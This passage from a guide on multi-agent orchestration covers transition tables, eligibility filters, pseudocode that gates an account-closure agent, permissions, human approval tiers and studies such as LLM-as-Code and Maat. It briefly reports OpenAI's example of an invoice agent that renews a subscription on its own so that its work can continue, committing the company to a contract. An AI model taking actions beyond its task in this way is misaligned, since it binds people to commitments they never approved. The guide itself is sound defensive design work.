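AG2's *FSM Group Chat* describes a conversation with such a table as a finite-state machine, a system that is in one state at a time and moves between states by set rules. Here the state is the agent whose turn it is. In the guide's example, five agents count upwards, each adding one to the previous number. A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1) possible transitions from one agent to another, so this team has 20, of which the table allows only seven.

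The model still selects whether the critic or the executor speaks after the engineer agent. The right choice depends on whether the engineer's number is a multiple of three, a rule that appears only in the agents' descriptions. If the model got the arithmetic wrong, it could activate the wrong agent, and the table would permit it. The model made no such mistake in the guide's printed run, but a line of code could have applied the rule without that risk.

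A selection function in ordinary code replaces the model's choice. This removes two causes of wrong activations, since there is no model to mislead and no model answer that the software might fail to read. But the function can match text too literally. The one in AG2's planning example searches for "Approve", so it would activate the engineer after "Don't Approve this yet" but not after "I approve". If none of its rules for the last speaker applies, it makes the software pick an agent at random. A button that records the administrator's decision would be more dependable than a search for a word.

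### The closure agent in pseudocode

The support company can keep its selector model and still make the closure agent unavailable until a customer has confirmed that she wants to leave. The company needs a filter as well as a fixed table, because the agent's availability depends on whether that customer has confirmed. The filter checks the facts of the case before the model chooses an agent.

```
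allowed_next = {
    customer:  [billing, refunds, technical, closure],
    billing:   [technical, closure],
    refunds:   [billing],
    technical: [billing],
    closure:   []
}

function eligible(last_speaker, case):
    agents = copy of allowed_next[last_speaker]
    if not case.closure_confirmed:
        remove closure from agents
    return agents

function choose_next(last_speaker, case):
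    agents = eligible(last_speaker, case)
    if agents is empty:
        return end_of_run
    if case.turns >= 12:
        return human
    answer = ask_selector(agents + [none], case.messages)
    if answer is none:
        return end_of_run
    if answer is not in agents:
        return human
    return answer
```

The company's website sets `closure_confirmed` when the customer presses a button on her account page and confirms her choice. No agent can change the value, and it expires when the conversation ends so it can't affect the next customer.

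For the customer who was charged twice and threatens to leave, the code works like this:

1. The table allows all four specialists to follow a customer's message.
2. She has not confirmed a closure, so the filter removes the closure agent and leaves billing, refunds and technical.
3. The selector returns `closure` anyway, because the message mentions closing an account.
4. That name isn't in the list, so the software passes the case to a person. The closure agent receives no request.

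The check in step 4 is essential. It prevents the closure agent from running through this function without a confirmed request, even if the selector picks it every time. AutoGen doesn't apply such a check to the previous speaker, which can still run if the model names it.

The guarantee doesn't cover other ways of starting the agent, such as a chat channel that activates it directly or another agent that calls it as a tool. The tool that closes accounts therefore needs a check of its own:

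```
function close_account(account):
    if the website has no confirmed request for this account:
        refuse
    close the account
```

The code still allows many errors. For the double charge, the authorised set is {billing}, but the refunds and technical agents are also eligible, and the code accepts either if the selector names it. If a customer confirms the closure and then writes, "But first take off the second charge," the closure agent becomes eligible although billing should act first. The developer could exclude the closure agent while the billing system shows an open dispute, but that works only if somebody has recorded the dispute. The code also doesn't check the agents' replies, so the billing agent could still tell the customer that her account is closed.

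The filter also causes a missed activation. A customer who writes "Please close my account today" hasn't pressed the button, so the closure agent can't help her. Another agent, or the software itself, has to send her a link to the confirmation page.

### Limits on access, tools and spending

AI Agent Index's *AI Agents*, an entry on ServiceNow in a catalogue hosted at MIT, describes an access list that determines who can discover or invoke an agent and a separate setting for the data the agent can use once invoked. Such a list could stop agents from recruiting each other in the way ServiceNow's defaults allowed. But if the list checks the identity of the user who started the conversation, it may offer little protection when that user is an administrator with access to everything.

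Tool permissions limit the damage when the wrong agent runs. *Predictable task execution*, part of Amazon Web Services' guidance on agents, recommends giving each agent the minimum access it needs, so that an unexpected decision by the model affects only the systems that agent is allowed to use. For example, a billing agent that has no tool for closing accounts can't close one, whatever message it receives.

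Permissions that are each correct can still allow an action that nobody asked for. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was not part of the task. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. For instance, the billing agent could have permission to reverse one particular charge instead of any charge below $50.

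Requiring human approval lets a reviewer stop an action that is valid under every rule but wrong in context. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the run. If the reviewer doesn't respond within a set time, the request should go to a second reviewer or the system should take a safe default, such as leaving an account open when the proposed action is to close it.

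Turn and spending limits stop loops, such as AutoGen's livelock or the two agents that replied to each other for nine days. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP02 Implement workflow orchestration security controls* also recommends circuit breakers, which stop the system from calling an agent that keeps failing and set the run aside for investigation. These limits cap the total damage but don't prevent the orchestrator from activating the wrong agent. An agent can close an account in one turn, and a $50 spending limit allows a mistaken refund of $48.

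The software also needs a safe default for when selection fails. The state machine in *CLARITY* (2025), a medical triage assistant, has a named default state and a maximum number of attempts. In *MetaAgent* (2025), a system that designs teams of agents automatically, the current agent continues until a transition condition holds or the run reaches its limit. This suits an agent halfway through writing a program, but in the support system it could keep a wrongly activated closure agent running. The pseudocode instead passes the case to a person, which takes longer but can't start another agent by accident.

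### Should a model decide the order of fixed steps?

The pseudocode keeps the loop in ordinary code and calls the model only to get a name. In many systems, the model also decides what to do next and when to stop. In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that giving the model this control is a design mistake that better prompts and models can't fully correct.

They divide a workflow into two kinds of work. The system must carry out looping, branching and sequencing exactly as specified, and programming languages guarantee this. Summarising a text or judging whether a check has passed requires interpretation, which is what language models are for. A model samples each output from a probability distribution, so if it decides the next step, it samples that decision too.

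Their example is a task to fetch eight web pages, summarise each one and write a report. A model in charge of the whole task might fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop visits all eight in order and calls the model only for the summaries. Without the loop, the model would have to decide what to do next 17 times, once for each fetch, each summary and the report. If it got each decision right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole sequence right only 84% of the time (0.99¹⁷). A better model would raise that figure, but the loop raises it to 100%. The model can still write bad summaries in either case.

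Qi and colleagues also reject some common remedies. Forcing the model to answer in a fixed format guarantees a valid answer but not a correct one. In the support system, `closure` is a valid name even when it is the wrong agent to activate. Having the model write a plan for code to execute only moves the problem to the plan, because the code will execute a bad plan too.

The support company's rule that closing an account comes last is a fixed step that belongs in code, but deciding what "I want out" means takes judgement. The paper claims that the model can't alter the program's execution path. This is too strong for routing, because the paper's own design lets a program query the model for the next stage and branch on the answer. The model can therefore still pick the wrong path, though only from those the developer wrote.

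The evidence comes from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer's graphical interface. An agent built on this design with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks in three of the benchmark's domains, using at most 15 steps. The best competing system completed 80.4% with up to 100 steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the design completed 72.1%. The researchers took the competitors' scores from a public leaderboard instead of running the systems themselves, so the agents may have differed in their prompts and tools as well as in what controlled the steps. The paper gives no results for a second agent built the same way, and the researchers accept that letting a model control the steps may suit exploratory work with no known structure.

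A more tightly controlled comparison had mixed results. In *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, Lwin and Kumar (2026) had a single agent translate programs from COBOL, an old business programming language, into Python. They kept the models, prompts and tools the same and changed only whether code or the model controlled the sequence of steps.

| Model | Average share of tests passed, code in control | Same, model in control | Runs that passed every test, code in control | Same, model in control |
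|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

With code in control, the translations passed slightly more tests on average, the worst runs did slightly better, and the agent used as little as two sevenths of the tokens. But with the model in control, more runs produced a program that passed every test, possibly because the model could choose a different repair when something went wrong. Lwin and Kumar conclude that fixed control is cheaper and more stable without any loss of quality, but its lower rate of complete successes seems to contradict the claim about quality.

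Neither study measured whether the right agent acted. They support fixed control mainly for tasks whose steps are known in advance, and the cost savings look better established than any gain in success.

### Checking what one agent passes to another

Code can also examine the content of a handoff. In *Maat*, Elina (2026) describes a proprietary system that compares each handoff with a written contract before the receiving agent sees it. In a demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount when the contract allows only 10%, and Maat blocks the handoff to the invoicing agent. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same handoff under the same configuration always gets the same verdict.

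A check like this could catch some of the wrong selections that the support company's transition table allows. If the refunds agent handles only returned and cancelled orders, the code could require every request to it to include the number of a returned or cancelled order. The customer with the double charge has no such order, so the code would reject the request even if the selector had chosen the refunds agent.

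Elina tested Maat in six simulated workflows, including hospital triage, insurance claims and software development, with 6 to 15 agents each. All the agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. The 522 trials included planted errors, such as a changed patient identity, and a program scored each run on seven checks. The first version of the paper reported better scores with Maat in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim after discovering that three of the scoring programs gave full marks whenever Maat stopped a run early, even if it had found no real error.

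The revised paper compares pairs of runs in which Maat either let the work finish or stopped it because of a verified error. In these pairs, the average score rose by between 7.7% and 29.1% in five workflows and barely changed in software development. But this comparison leaves out false alarms. Elina read all 94 cases in which Maat stopped a run and judged 35 of them (37%) to be false alarms, including 17 of the 22 in hospital triage. When Elina counted the false alarms as failures, the runs with Maat scored worse than those without it in four of the six workflows.

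Of the 35 false alarms, 22 began with a circuit breaker that kept its state from earlier trials and switched the checks to their strictest level. Another eight occurred because Maat treated a correct empty answer, such as "no declared allergies", as missing information. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but the revised paper doesn't include new live runs.

The evidence is weakest on which agent should act. One of Maat's seven components checks whether agents stay within their declared roles, but Elina acknowledges that public testing of it "remains limited", and the six workflows mostly tested other components. The results therefore support checking amounts, identities and required fields at handoffs, provided the rules are right, but they don't show that Maat can prevent an unintended activation.

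### What AWS recommends

AWS's *Multi-agent orchestration* advises against naming particular agents in the orchestrator's code, because the company would then have to change the code whenever it replaced an agent. It recommends that the orchestrator instead select a suitable agent from a registry that describes each agent's abilities. Each critical agent should also have an ordered list of substitutes in case it fails.

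AWS calls this routing "deterministic", but it is less predictable than that word implies. According to AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP02 Classify agents with a thorough capability taxonomy*, the orchestrator finds agents by searching their written descriptions for a match in meaning, and the results depend heavily on how well those descriptions are written. A closure agent whose description closely matches "I'll close my account" could rank first here too. Automatic substitution is also risky. If the billing agent is unavailable, the orchestrator may choose the refunds agent because it also handles money, even though the designer never authorised it to deal with disputed charges. A developer who uses a registry should therefore apply the eligibility filter to the search results and to every substitute.

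Other AWS guides do give models a role in routing. In *Workflow for routing*, a model classifies each request before passing it to a specialist, and *Orchestration models* presents rule-based and model-led control as complementary. AWS also advises giving a system more freedom to act only when the task is complex enough to require it. For the support company, this advice favours a selector that returns one agent's name over an orchestrator that plans the whole case.

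### Where fixed rules fail

Fixed rules cover only the situations someone foresaw. That is why a rule for "close my account" misses "I want out", and why the rule-based router in *OrchestraBench* failed on misleading cases. AWS's *Routing dynamic dispatch patterns* warns that static routing logic adapts poorly when a system has many models and abilities. A stricter table can't solve this, because the hard part is understanding the request.

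Rules also need upkeep. If the support company adds a fifth specialist, someone has to decide on eight more possible transitions between specialists, four to the new agent and four from it. AG2 accepts a list of either allowed or forbidden transitions. Forgetting an entry in the allowed list causes a missed activation, while forgetting one in the forbidden list leaves an unwanted agent eligible, so the allowed list is safer for an agent that can close accounts. Registries need upkeep too, and AWS warns that one can stop matching the deployed agents within weeks unless every deployment updates it.

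A fixed rule can also depend on a model's judgement. *Structure Matters* (2026) describes a therapy chatbot whose code moves the conversation through 12 states. One rule keeps the conversation in a certain state until the user has sent at least two messages, which the code can check by counting. But at a later branch, the code relies on a language model to classify the user's emotional state as positive or negative. If the model misclassifies that state, the code follows the wrong branch.

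The support company would have the same weakness if a model set `closure_confirmed` after reading the conversation. Suppose 10,000 customers threaten to leave and the model mistakes 1% of the threats for confirmed requests. The closure agent then becomes eligible in 100 cases. If the selector independently chose the agent in 2% of those cases, the agent would run twice. But a message that misled the first model could easily mislead the selector too, and in the worst case the agent would run in all 100. The button on the account page avoids this because no model interprets it.

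### Dividing the work between prompt, code and people

The choice of control should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. AWS sorts actions into three tiers. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions alone, must notify an operator about medium-risk ones, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. *Agentic Accountability* uses four tiers, and the strictest prohibits the action.

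Sending everything to a human for approval is a poor safeguard. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that reviewers then approve requests without scrutiny. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports that Amazon's Brandwine compared the problem to hospital emergency rooms, where a new nurse responds to every alarm but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones.

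A rough calculation can show when a review is worth its cost. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, and *r* the cost of a review. Review is worthwhile when *pdL* exceeds *r*, which means when

*p* > *r* / (*dL*)

Suppose, as before, that a wrongly closed account costs $200 and an unnecessary reply costs 20 cents, and that a review costs $2 and catches 90% of mistakes. Reviewing closures pays if more than about 1.1% of them would be wrong. If tired reviewers catch only half the mistakes, the threshold rises to 2%. Reviewing replies would cost more than it saves even if every reply were unnecessary. The formula leaves out the delay that reviews add to correct requests, and *L* should include any harm to the customer as well as the company's costs.

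In the support system, the work could be divided like this:

| Decision or action | If it goes wrong | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between billing and technical | Another message can correct it | Routing prompt, tested regularly |
| Staying silent while another agent works | The customer gets an unnecessary reply | Prompt, with a turn limit in code |
| Reversing one duplicate charge | The company can reinstate the charge if it notices | Code that checks the charge records and notifies staff |
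| Paying a large refund | The money may be hard to recover | Code that enforces a limit, with staff approval above it |
| Closing an account | The customer may lose her data | Code that requires the customer's own confirmation |
| Deleting billing records | The company loses its evidence of past payments | No agent has the tool |

In the lower rows, code or a reviewer also provides protection, but the prompt still matters because it can reduce the number of bad requests that reach them.

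The person who approves an action can be the customer. For an account closure, her own confirmation is a better check than an employee's review, because she usually knows more about what she wants, but the page must make clear what she will lose. Staff approval is more useful when the decision depends on company policy, as with a large refund.

Developers can also make the action itself less dangerous. If the closure tool suspended the account and waited 30 days to delete the data, a customer could reverse a mistaken closure by logging in within that time. The company would still want the customer's confirmation before closing the account.
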